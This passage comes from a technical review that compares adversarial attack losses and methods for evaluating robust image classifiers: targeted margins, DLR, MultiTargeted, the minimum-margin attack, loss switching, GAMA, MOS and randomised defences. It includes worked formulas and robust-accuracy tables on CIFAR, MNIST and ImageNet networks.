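Class $a$ cannot overtake the true class, because its difference is still −0.2 at $\delta = 1$, but class $b$ can, with a difference of +0.3 at $\delta = -1$. The CW loss is the larger of the two differences. For positive $\delta$, the runner-up is $a$, so an attack that starts there and takes small steps moves toward $\delta = 1$ and fails. An attack that starts at a negative $\delta$ succeeds, so one random start succeeds half of the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time. One run for each wrong class always succeeds. In a more extreme example by Gowal and colleagues, an attack with two random starts succeeds only 25% of the time.

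They also sampled a million random classifiers of this kind. Where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random starts found one in 96.16% of cases. It always succeeded when both wrong classes could overtake the true class, but succeeded in only 92.39% of cases when just one could. This problem matters most for robust networks, because few wrong classes can overtake the true class in them.

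The runner-up class can also change during an attack. On a linear classifier, the attack only switches to a class whose margin it can raise faster, so it does not switch back before it reaches the edge of the perturbation budget. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the attack may alternate between two classes, and a step towards one may partly undo the previous step towards the other.

### The targeted margin and MultiTargeted

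Gowal and colleagues remove the maximum. Their attack, MultiTargeted, picks a target class $t$ and maximises the targeted margin:

$$L_t(z, y) = z_t - z_y$$

The weights stay at +1 on the target logit and −1 on the true-class logit throughout the run. If the targeted margin is positive, the true class no longer has the highest logit, so the network misclassifies the input even if it predicts a third class. MultiTargeted counts any misclassification as a success, so it is an untargeted attack built from targeted losses. The objective $f_6$ in the CW attack of 2016 is stricter because it requires the target to have a higher logit than every other class.

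MultiTargeted takes a new target at each restart. If there are many classes, the user can limit it to the wrong classes with the highest logits. The argument for the method begins with an identity:

$$\max_{x'} \max_{t \neq y} (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \neq y} \max_{x'} (z_t - z_y)$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted inputs. Searching class by class loses nothing as long as each search finds its own maximum. On a linear classifier, each difference $z_t - z_y$ is linear in the input, and gradient ascent in a convex region reaches its maximum from any starting point. The CW loss is the largest of several linear functions, so it can have several local maxima. Gowal and colleagues prove that one run for each wrong class finds the best adversarial example if the network is linear within the budget. The proof does not cover curved networks, and they construct examples with non-convex regions in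 which either method does better.

MultiTargeted and untargeted PGD were compared at equal numbers of gradient steps. The untargeted PGD results come from the strongest combination found in a search over optimisers, step sizes and losses, including cross-entropy and the CW loss. MultiTargeted used one fixed setting, with a step size that fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001. The table gives robust accuracy.

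| Network | Steps per image | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| Gowal, MNIST, large | 180,000 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| Gowal, MNIST, small | 180,000 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are only about half a percentage point, but untargeted PGD did not match them when given more random restarts. On the Mądry network, MultiTargeted with one run per target beat untargeted PGD with hundreds of restarts.

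On the two larger MNIST networks, untargeted PGD was stronger than MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues explain this by how close each network is to linear. On a strongly curved network, each target has many local maxima and needs many restarts of its own. To measure linearity, they collected the gradients of all logits at random points around test images and examined how many directions these gradients spanned. The CIFAR-10 networks and the small MNIST network were closer to linear than the larger MNIST networks. With nine times as many steps, MultiTargeted came within 0.1 points of PGD's result on the large MNIST network. The explanation fits all five networks, but that is a small sample.

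MultiTargeted was also stronger on three ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255, even when it tried only the top two wrong classes. Under untargeted PGD, a network with additional denoising layers appeared to differ in robustness from the same architecture without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust. Gowal and colleagues suggest that attacks can reach fewer wrong classes on the denoising network, which makes untargeted PGD miss more errors.

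### The targeted DLR loss

Croce and Hein define the targeted version of DLR as

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(z, y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

The numerator contains the targeted margin. The new denominator is necessary because the old one, $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$, equals the numerator when the true class ranks first and the target ranks third, since then $z_{(1)} = z_y$ and $z_{(3)} = z_t$. The loss is then −1 whatever the logits are, and its gradient is zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this but requires at least four classes. It also removes the plateau of untargeted DLR at misclassified points where the true class ranks third, provided that the target ranks first.

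For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the first class true, the denominator is 4.5. The next table gives the loss and its weights for each possible target. The weights were calculated for this report and multiplied by the denominator to make them easier to compare.

| Target | Loss | True class | Runner-up | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | −0.44 | −0.56 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
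| Third | −0.89 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| Fourth | −1.11 | +0.11 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.44 |

In the last row, the attack raises the true class's logit because the weight on the true class has the same sign as $(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2 - z_t$, which is never negative when the target ranks fourth or lower. On a ten-class network, seven of the nine targets start at those ranks. The loss can still rise, because the target gains on the classes just above it, and the weight on the true class becomes negative once the target ranks third without a tie. The targeted margin lowers the true class's logit from the first step.

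### Five restarts against nine targets

Croce and Hein compared APGD on the untargeted DLR loss, with five random restarts, to APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with nine target classes. Nine targets cover all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but only a small part of the 999 on ImageNet.

The targeted attack gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of the 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was between 1 and 3.5 points on 22 of them and about 12 points on three. The table shows nine CIFAR-10 networks, with the untargeted CW results for comparison.

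| Network | CW, untargeted | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 60.48% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Alayrac | 61.13% | 62.03% | 56.27% |
| Ding | 50.25% | 50.26% | 41.74% |
| Mądry | about 45.6% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Feature scattering | about 51.6% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | about 64.4% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Sensible | about 53.0% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
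| Bilateral, second network | about 63.8% | 36.58% | 29.73% |
| Atzmon | about 40.0% | 44.50% | 41.16% |

The one exception among the 36 is a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues. It computes a discontinuous function, so its gradients are unreliable for attacks with any loss. Its robust accuracy was 32.34% under the targeted attack, compared with 31.27% under the untargeted attack and 20.44% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

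The attack with five restarts of 100 steps took 500 steps in total, while the attack on nine targets took 900. The extra steps probably explain little of the difference on CIFAR-10, because more restarts did little to help untargeted PGD in the experiments by Gowal and colleagues.

On MNIST, the targeted attack did worse on six of nine networks, by up to 1.4 points, despite its larger budget. It did better on two, by 0.38 points each, and both attacks broke every image on the ninth. This agrees with the MultiTargeted results, because the targeted attack uses only one starting point per class, and attacks on strongly curved networks need more.

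FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change, gained much less from fixed targets. At each step, its untargeted version considers the decision boundary with every wrong class, not just the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit. On the 32 CIFAR-10 networks where Croce and Hein ran both versions, targeting lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.3 points for FAB and 2.4 points for APGD with the DLR loss. FAB differs from APGD in other ways, but the contrast suggests that an untargeted attack that always follows the runner-up misses many errors for that reason.

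### Separating the ratio from the targets

Unlike untargeted APGD on the CW loss, AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack divides the margin by a gap between logits and tries several targets. On the 17 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier, where untargeted DLR is slightly weaker than the CW loss, adding the nine targets to DLR lowers average robust accuracy from 49.8% to 47.0%. The targeted DLR attack alone comes within 0.3 points of the complete AutoAttack on each network, so nearly all of AutoAttack's advantage there comes from the targets.

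On the five networks where DLR clearly beats the CW loss, adding targets to DLR lowers robust accuracy by another 7 to 12 points, but how much the ratio and the targets each contribute may depend on which is added first. Croce and Hein did not run a targeted CW attack. It might find many of the same errors without the ratio, or the imbalance between logit gradients might misdirect it too. On the Atzmon network, which has very large logits, even nine targets do not make up for the harm done by the ratio, and targeted DLR remains about one point weaker than the untargeted CW loss.

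Gao and colleagues compared targeted losses by running 20 steps of PGD with each against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The losses differed only in how they scaled the targeted margin. The next table shows how many of 10,000 images were misclassified, including those the network gets wrong without an attack.

| Loss | Misclassified images | Missed by the plain margin | Found only by the plain margin |
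|---|---|---|---|
| Plain targeted margin | 5,219 | – | – |
| Difference of probabilities | 5,172 | 4 | 51 |
| Margin divided by gap between largest and smallest logit | 5,121 | 3 | 101 |
| Targeted DLR | 5,078 | 2 | 143 |

The plain margin is 1.4 points stronger than targeted DLR. DLR succeeds on only two images where the margin fails, so running it as well adds almost nothing here. The early detour in the DLR gradient could be the reason, since an attack with 20 small steps has little time to recover. A longer attack might narrow the gap.

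The second row is the targeted version of Xie and colleagues' probability-margin loss, which beat the CW loss in untargeted attacks. The targeted version is slightly weaker than the plain margin. That would be expected if the untargeted loss's advantage comes from taking several classes into account before the attack settles on one, but the result comes from a single network and a short attack.

Longer attacks give similar results. Gao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with the targeted margin alone, using 100 steps for each of nine targets, as AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack does, and measured a robust accuracy of 46.11%. All four attacks in AutoAttack together left 46.12%, so targeted DLR alone can't have brought it any lower than that. On the TRADES network, MultiTargeted reached 53.07% and targeted DLR 53.10%, a difference of three images, although MultiTargeted took 200 times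 as many steps.

These tests show that the ratio is unnecessary on ordinary adversarially trained networks once the attack has fixed targets, but they didn't include the networks on which the ratio helped most. Ma and colleagues call targeted DLR the strongest attack in AutoAttack and replace it in their own ensemble with a targeted version of margin decomposition. That attack also optimizes individual terms of the margin in its first stage, so the replacement doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio either.

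### The minimum-margin attack

The minimum-margin (MM) attack by Gao and colleagues combines the targeted margin with APGD's rule for reducing the step size and a way of going through the targets that takes less computation. The attack ranks the wrong classes by their probability at the original image and keeps only the first few. It targets the highest-ranked class first, stops if the network misclassifies the image, and otherwise moves on to the next class. The number of classes in the dataset therefore hardly affects the amount of computation.

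MM3 uses three targets and MM5 uses five, both with 20 steps per target. MM+ uses nine targets and 100 steps. The table gives robust accuracy and computing time for networks with the small ResNet-18 architecture. AutoAttack here means the standard set of attacks, which includes targeted DLR and targeted FAB.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time | SVHN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
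| PGD on CW, 20 steps | 49.95% | 62 s | 25.60% | 64 s | 54.50% | 164 s |
| MM3 | 46.69% | 126 s | 22.98% | 91 s | 49.15% | 332 s |
| MM5 | 46.34% | 182 s | 22.72% | 137 s | 48.69% | 587 s |
| MM+ | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 22.53% | 746 s | 47.29% | 4,431 s |
| AutoAttack | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 22.53% | 2,967 s | 47.36% | 25,116 s |

On CIFAR-10, MM3 takes about twice as long as PGD on the CW loss and leaves robust accuracy 3.3 points lower. With a fixed step size, MM3 left robust accuracy at 48.23%, so attacking one target class at a time accounts for about 1.7 points of the difference and the adaptive step size for about 1.5.

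The number of steps doesn't explain the effect of the targets. With fixed steps, the best untargeted CW result on this network was 48.45%, from a 40-step run. Three targets with ten steps each, at most 30 in total, left 47.02%.

Attacking three target classes is nearly as effective as attacking nine. In the versions with fixed steps, going from three to nine lowered robust accuracy by only 0.42 points on CIFAR-10, 0.41 on CIFAR-100 and 0.61 on SVHN. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes after a preliminary PGD attack instead of at the original image. This recovered at least about three quarters of that difference on each dataset, which indicates that the most vulnerable class sometimes ranks low at the original image. They still recommend ranking at the original image because it requires no extra steps.

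The MM paper attributes MultiTargeted's weaker results to a fixed step size, but the published MultiTargeted method reduces its step size twice in each run. The weaker results were on MNIST, which the MM paper did not test, so we don't know whether MM would do better there.

MM+ matches AutoAttack in about a quarter of the time or less, and it saves most of that time by leaving out other attacks. Run alone on the CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack took 3,768 seconds and FAB took 2,181. Both found almost nothing that MM+ missed on these networks. Square Attack matters more where gradients are unreliable, as on the Xiao network and many MNIST networks, and an evaluator who uses only MM+ gives up that check.

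Attacking nine targets still takes far more computation than one untargeted run. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes targeted APGD as very effective but computationally demanding, and proposes an untargeted attack that comes close to its performance by changing the loss partway through.

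## Changing the loss during the attack

An untargeted attack can change its loss partway through. Al-Najjar and Jelasity take the first gradient from cross-entropy and all later ones from DLR. Several earlier attacks also changed the loss and beat attacks that used a single loss. It is less clear why this works, because few studies recorded what happens during the search.

Two linear examples from earlier sections show how the losses could complement each other. In the example with one input coordinate $\delta$, only class $b$ can overtake the true class, and only at negative $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.1$, class $a$ is the runner-up, so an attack on the CW loss moves right and fails. Cross-entropy depends on the logits of both wrong classes. Moving left raises $b$'s logit 1.5 times as fast as moving right raises $a$'s, and this outweighs $a$'s slightly higher logit, so an attack on cross-entropy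 moves left. Once $\delta$ is negative, $b$ is the runner-up, and an attack that switches to the CW loss keeps moving left until $b$ overtakes the true class. Switching works only for starting points up to about 0.16.

In Robey and colleagues' three-class example, cross-entropy fails because it leads the attack to the top of the permitted disc, where the classifier is still correct. If the attack then switches to the CW loss and a small displacement breaks the tie between the wrong classes, it moves along the edge of the disc to an adversarial example. An attack can therefore use cross-entropy to help choose a direction and then a margin loss to help finish the search.

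### A single gradient from another loss

APGD computes the loss and its gradient at the starting point before its main loop. For networks with randomness, it averages this first gradient over several passes, but on a deterministic network every pass gives the same result. Al-Najjar and Jelasity change only which loss each phase uses. Variant A uses cross-entropy for the first gradient and untargeted DLR in the main loop, and Variant B does the reverse.

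They tested both variants on eight wide residual networks (WRN), using 100 steps, one start, and a budget of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 128/255 for $\ell_2$. The table gives robust accuracy. The two numbers in each network's name are its depth and width.

| Network | CE | Variant B | DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.28% | 69.55% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
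| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 73.48% | 72.88% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 44.06% | 43.01% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.12% | 47.19% | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 42.70% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 68.27% | 67.51% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 37.43% | 36.45% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, $\ell_2$ | 84.45% | 84.06% | 83.86% | 83.68% | 83.65% | 83.63% |
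| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, $\ell_2$ | 85.63% | 85.30% | 85.20% | 84.96% | 84.89% | 84.85% |

Variant A+ adds a short phase between the first gradient and the DLR steps. At each step of this phase, the attack finds the class with the tenth-highest logit and minimises the targeted DLR loss for that class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from the class. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which have ten classes, the chosen class is the one with the lowest logit.

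This phase also affects other classes, as the formula shows. Suppose the true class ranks first, and let $N$ be its lead over the tenth class and $D$ its lead over the average of the third and fourth. Multiplied by $D$, the weights are $1 - N/D$ on the true class, $-1$ on the tenth, $N/(2D)$ on each of the third and fourth, and 0 on the runner-up. If the top four logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the tenth is −3, these weights are about −0.78, −1, 0.89, 0.89 and 0. The attack therefore lowers the true class and raises the third and fourth, whereas untargeted DLR would lower the third. This may give other classes a chance to become the runner-up.

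The phase ends when the tenth-ranked class becomes more stable. After each step, the attack computes the share of images in a batch of 128 whose tenth-ranked class is unchanged from the previous step. It switches to ordinary DLR when this share rises by more than the average size of its earlier changes. If the share goes from 30% to 38%, 43% and 61%, the changes are 8, 5 and 18 points, and the attack switches after the third change because 18 exceeds the earlier average of 6.5. It then switches at the same step for all later batches.

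On the first network, A+ took 275 seconds and targeted DLR took 1,938. Across the eight networks, targeted DLR took 5 to 8 times as long as A+. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also attacked four RobustBench networks, with five restarts for the untargeted attacks. A+ came within 0.16 points of targeted DLR on each, but its speed advantage was much smaller, with targeted DLR taking less than twice as long.

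They suggest replacing APGD on DLR with Variant A or A+ in AutoAttack. Their results give little reason to do so in the standard version, which already includes targeted DLR. When they combined targeted DLR with an untargeted attack, using A+ instead of plain DLR never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.03 points. The variants are more useful when an evaluator can do only one untargeted run.

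### Why the first gradient could matter

APGD's first step has size $2\epsilon$, so under the $\ell_\infty$ norm Variant A starts its DLR search from the point that a single-step attack on cross-entropy would reach. Robust accuracy falls by 0.2 to 1.1 points on each of the 12 networks, which is too consistent to be chance. The drop must come from where the search begins, because every step after the first uses DLR.

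Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy is better for initialisation and DLR for the main phase. They base this on Variant A beating Variant B, but these variants differ in both phases. Isolating the effect of the first gradient requires holding the main loss fixed. With DLR in the main loop, taking the first gradient from cross-entropy lowers robust accuracy by 0.6 points on average over the eight networks. With cross-entropy in the main loop, taking it from DLR lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 points. Both changes strengthen the attack, which suggests that it helps to start with a different loss from the main one. The results do not show that cross-entropy is the better loss to start with.

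APGD returns to its best point when it halves the step size, which could also contribute to Variant A's result. If the program records the starting point's cross-entropy as the initial best loss, DLR cannot exceed it while the image is correctly classified, because cross-entropy is positive and DLR is never positive on such an image. The attack would then return to the starting point at every halving until it succeeded, like several short runs with progressively smaller steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not say which value their program records. This effect cannot explain Variant B's result, because its starting value comes from DLR and any cross-entropy value exceeds it.

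Running Variant A with the starting value recomputed under DLR would rule this out. Taking the first step in a random direction would show whether the cross-entropy gradient contributes anything specific. The study also did not test the CW loss in the main loop.

### Random output directions and a fading penalty

The idea of treating the early steps differently goes back at least to 2020. Random starting points that differ in their pixels may still give nearly the same logits, so restarts can repeat the same search. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity can be Transferred*, addressed this with ODI (Output Diversified Initialization), which Ma and colleagues also tested on networks with imbalanced gradients. ODI draws a random number $w_i$ for each class and uses the first few steps to increase

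$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i z_i$$

During the early steps, each logit has weight $w_i$ whatever the true class is, so these steps may even raise the true-class logit. The attack then maximises an ordinary loss. This start made the CW loss much more effective in Ma and colleagues' tests, so the early steps can help without using the true class.

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add a temporary term to the margin between probabilities. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

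$$\max_{i \neq y} p_i(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda \, \|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

where $x'$ is the current input and $x$ the original image. In a run of 100 steps, $\lambda$ falls from 50 to 0 over the first 25, and the remaining steps use only the margin.

The extra term rewards any change in the probabilities. Its gradient is

$$2\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\big) \, \nabla p_i(x')$$

so the attack pushes each class further in the direction in which its probability has already moved. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum. The gradient is zero at the original image, where nothing has changed yet, but GAMA starts from a point where every pixel value has moved by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.

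They explain the benefit as a smoothing of the loss surface and illustrate it with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2$$

Climbing $f$ from $x = -2$ ends at a local maximum at $x = -1$, where $f = 1$. The global maximum, about 5.85, is at $x \approx 1.37$. Adding $(x+2)^2$ to $f$ removes the local maximum, so the climb continues to $x \approx 1.70$. As the weight of the added term falls to zero, the maximum moves back to $x \approx 1.37$ and the search follows it.

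GAMA's results on networks are good, although other changes contribute to them. On ten CIFAR-10 networks, a single run of GAMA gives a robust accuracy 0.9 to 3.1 points lower than a single run of APGD on DLR. It also comes within 0.4 points of an attack that targets the top five wrong classes in turn. Sriramanan and colleagues separate some of the causes on a TRADES network:

| Attack | 100 steps | 10 steps |
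|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 55.61% | 56.70% |
| PGD on the logit margin | 54.19% | 55.04% |
| PGD on the probability margin | 53.94% | 54.87% |
| PGD on the probability margin with the squared term | 53.73% | 54.96% |
| GAMA | 53.29% | 54.95% |

With 100 steps, the squared term lowers robust accuracy by 0.21 points, and the complete attack lowers it by another 0.44. Part of the second drop comes from fading the term out and part from the random start, but the table does not separate them. With 10 steps, where $\lambda$ stays constant, the squared term does not improve the attack. It seems to help only if the attack later has enough time to concentrate on the margin. GAMA also depends on the softmax, which is why it failed on the Atzmon network.

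### Alternating cross-entropy and a margin loss

In 2022, Antoniou and colleagues tested switching losses with fewer other changes to the attack. They divided 100 steps of plain PGD into two or three equal stages, each with its own loss, and began each stage where the previous one had ended. They kept the step size at $\epsilon/4$ and started every run from the original image, so neither random starts nor step schedules could affect the comparison.

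The DLR formula printed in their paper mistakenly adds the two logits in the numerator instead of subtracting them. For logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this would give −2 instead of −0.5. Their results for DLR are close to those for the CW loss, as in other studies, so the error is probably only in the text.

The table gives average robust accuracies over their 15 CIFAR-10 networks, calculated from the individual results.

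| Use of the 100 steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.47% |
| DLR | 57.40% |
| CW | 56.95% |
| CW, then DLR | 56.94% |
| Weighted sum of cross-entropy and CW, two weightings | 57.09% and 56.87% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 56.25% |
| CW, then cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Two separate 50-step runs, one on cross-entropy and one on CW | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy, then CW | 55.80% |
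| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 55.76% |
| Cross-entropy, then CW, then DLR | 55.76% |

On all 25 networks in the study, switching from cross-entropy to either margin loss partway through the attack lowered robust accuracy more than using any one loss throughout. The gain was largest on ImageNet, where cross-entropy followed by CW left robust accuracy 1.7 to 2.6 points lower than the better of the two losses alone. Switching from CW to DLR gives no improvement. Antoniou and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two formulas, which is consistent with the two losses having similar gradients near the decision boundary.

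The order of the losses matters less than using both kinds. Starting with cross-entropy is about 0.4 to 0.5 points better than finishing with it, but even the worse order beats the CW loss alone by about 0.7 points. This agrees with the result for Variant B, which improved on cross-entropy even though its order was supposedly wrong.

Most of the gain seems to come from trying both losses, which break partly different images. In the separate runs, each loss gets 50 steps from the original image, and an image counts as broken if either run succeeds. This gives about three quarters of the improvement over the CW loss. Antoniou and colleagues attribute the gain to the better starting point that the first stage gives the second, but continuing from that point adds another 0.3 points.

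An attack that spends half of its steps on cross-entropy uses that loss far more than Variant A, which uses it for a single gradient, but one comparison suggests that the amount matters little. The two studies almost certainly attacked the same CIFAR-100 network by Rebuffi and colleagues. Plain PGD with 50 steps on cross-entropy and 50 on DLR left a robust accuracy of 32.50%, and Variant A left 32.43%. Variant A also had APGD's automatic step size and five restarts, so the simpler attack did nearly as well with a fifth of the steps.

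Antoniou and colleagues also ran their three-stage attack with the step schedules of GAMA and of margin decomposition, which optimises a single logit term first. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the three-stage attack gave lower robust accuracy than GAMA on 11 and lower than margin decomposition on 13, usually by less than 0.3 points. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that switching losses, rather than smoothing or balancing gradients, could explain why both older attacks succeed. The results make this plausible for ordinary networks, but they are weaker evidence about margin decomposition because the comparison left out the networks with imbalanced gradients, where that attack had its largest gains.

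### Several losses at once

An attack can also pursue several losses at every step. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, do this with a set of $K$ adversarial examples for each image, where $K$ here is the size of the set and not the number of classes. For each loss, the attack takes the highest value that any example in the set reaches. It then tries to raise the lowest of these values. Since minimum and maximum have jumps in their gradients, it uses a smooth version:

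$$g = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu} \Big)^{-1}$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th of $m$ losses, $\delta_k$ is the change to the input in the $k$-th example, and $\mu$ controls the smoothing. APGD then maximises $g$ using its usual rules.

This formula gives unequal influence to losses with different scales. For a single example, the gradient weights each loss in proportion to $e^{-f_i/\mu}$. With the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the worked example and $\mu = 1$, the CW loss gets about 75% of the weight, DLR 17% and cross-entropy 9%.

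Guo and colleagues' MOS-8 combines cross-entropy, a variant of cross-entropy, the CW loss, DLR and four losses from automated searches. They also tested two sets of three losses. MOS-3 uses cross-entropy, CW and DLR, and MOS-3* uses three of the losses from automated searches. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from their success rates. All attacks used 50 steps, and the number in brackets is the size of the set.

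| Network | APGD on CE | MOS-3 (1) | MOS-3* (1) | MOS-8 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2021, CIFAR-10 | 68.57% | 68.81% | 66.49% | 66.49% |
| Gowal 2020, CIFAR-10 | 68.11% | 68.37% | 66.09% | 66.08% |
| Rebuffi, CIFAR-10 | 69.55% | 69.77% | 66.97% | 66.90% |
| Salman, ImageNet | 40.98% | 41.18% | 39.14% | 38.86% |

On all four networks, an attack that maximises the three standard losses together is slightly weaker than one that maximises cross-entropy alone. Antoniou and colleagues also found that weighted sums of losses performed poorly. The same losses help when an attack uses them one after another, so the benefit depends on maximising each one separately for part of the attack.

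MOS-3* does much better with the same method, so the searched losses themselves matter. In separate APGD attacks with each of the eight losses, the strongest loss on each of the 17 networks was a searched one. Guo and colleagues do not give the individual results, so it is unclear how much the combination improves on its best single loss.

Two of the searched losses, one of which is $\sum_i \exp(10\, p_i / \max_j p_j)$, do not use the true class label. Both favour outputs where other probabilities are close to the highest one or where the highest one is low, and so favour spreading probability over several classes, as cross-entropy does early in an attack.

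One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the study appears to be the WRN-28-10 in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's table, since both papers report a robust accuracy of 70.28% with cross-entropy. On this network, MOS-8 with five examples reduces robust accuracy to 67.51%, and Variant A+ reduces it to 67.44%. A+ ran one example for 100 steps, while MOS-8 ran five for 50 steps each, so the simple sequence did as well with less than half the gradient computations.

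Guo and colleagues also examined which losses the final examples raise. They counted an example as raising a loss if it reached more than 75% of the highest normalised value in the set. By this measure, 61.3% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet raised all eight losses. They conclude that the losses rarely conflict. However, they measured only the final examples, and two losses can both be high at the end of a search even if their gradients pointed in different directions at the start.

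*DASH* combines complete attacks instead of losses and learns a weight for each one at every stage. The weight of the CW attack started high and fell during training. The paper attributes this mainly to the attack's margin term, which, with $\kappa = 0$, has no gradient once the network misclassifies the input, unlike the plain CW loss.

### What researchers have measured along the way

The most direct records of attack paths come from a study that kept the CW loss and changed the search method. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, replaced APGD's gradient with

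$$s^{(k)} = \nabla L(x^{(k)}) + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}$$

where $\beta^{(k)}$ depends on how the gradient has changed since the previous step. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), follows the sign of $s^{(k)}$ and otherwise uses APGD's step-size rules. It broke more images than APGD on 63 of 64 networks. On 17 CIFAR-100 networks, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.0 points.

APGD broke images quickly at first and then almost stopped, while ACG was still breaking new images at the end of the run. ACG also moved further between steps and changed the runner-up class more often. Yamamura and colleagues attribute its success to this wider search. The measurements fit their explanation, but ACG's different directions could cause the wider search and the success independently.

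In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) tested this by increasing the distance between consecutive points. The modified attack produced more varied outputs and was stronger than ACG, particularly on ImageNet networks. Increasing the distance does not always strengthen an attack, though, since fixed steps of $2\epsilon$ weaken PGD with the CW loss on most ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

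Antoniou and colleagues measured the same distance in attacks that switch losses, averaging over 100 images on each of three networks. With a single loss, the distance fell during the run and stayed small. When the attack switched losses, the distance rose suddenly. They take this as a sign that switching makes the search more diverse.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity used a constant step size, so a pixel value could move less than $\epsilon/4$ only if its gradient was zero or the projection held it back. Small distances therefore suggest that many values were already at the edge of their range and that the gradient kept pushing them outwards. These values can move again only if the gradient changes sign, so the jump suggests that the gradients of cross-entropy and the CW loss have opposite signs for many pixels at the point where the first stage gets stuck. The distance does not show whether the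 margin rises after the switch or whether a new class becomes the runner-up. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not report curves for either, so how a single different gradient improves the following 100 steps remains unmeasured.

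## Randomised defences and other cases where a bare misclassification is not enough

In the comparisons so far, an attack succeeded as soon as the network misclassified the input, however small the margin. The loss's behaviour beyond that point did not affect robust accuracy. That behaviour matters if the network's decision varies from run to run, if many images share one perturbation budget, or if the attacker also wants to fool a second network.

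### Networks whose decisions vary

A randomised defence makes the classifier partly random, so the same image can be classified correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The attacker therefore needs a point where errors are likely. Suppose the randomness shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. A point with an average CW loss of +0.1 is then misclassified in about 58% of runs, and a point with an average of +1 in about 98%.

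Randomness also makes the gradient noisy, so at each step of APGD, Croce and Hein run the network 20 times on the same input and use the average of the 20 gradients. If a pixel's gradient averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a single run gives the wrong sign about 37% of the time, while the average of 20 runs gives it about 7% of the time.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five classifications of each adversarial example. The networks come from Wang et al., Yang et al. and Grathwohl et al., and the three versions of JEM are from Grathwohl et al. The DLR loss is untargeted, and the last column uses the most effective attack for each image.

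| Network | Budget | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 8/255 | 82.39% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% |
| Yang, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.9% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| Yang, without | 8/255 | 87.2% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 92.82% | 7.19% | 12.63% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 92.31% | 9.15% | 13.85% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 90.99% | 11.69% | 15.88% | 9.92% |
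| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 92.82% | 42.98% | 47.74% | 42.55% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 92.34% | 46.08% | 49.71% | 45.49% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 91.03% | 49.10% | 52.55% | 47.97% |

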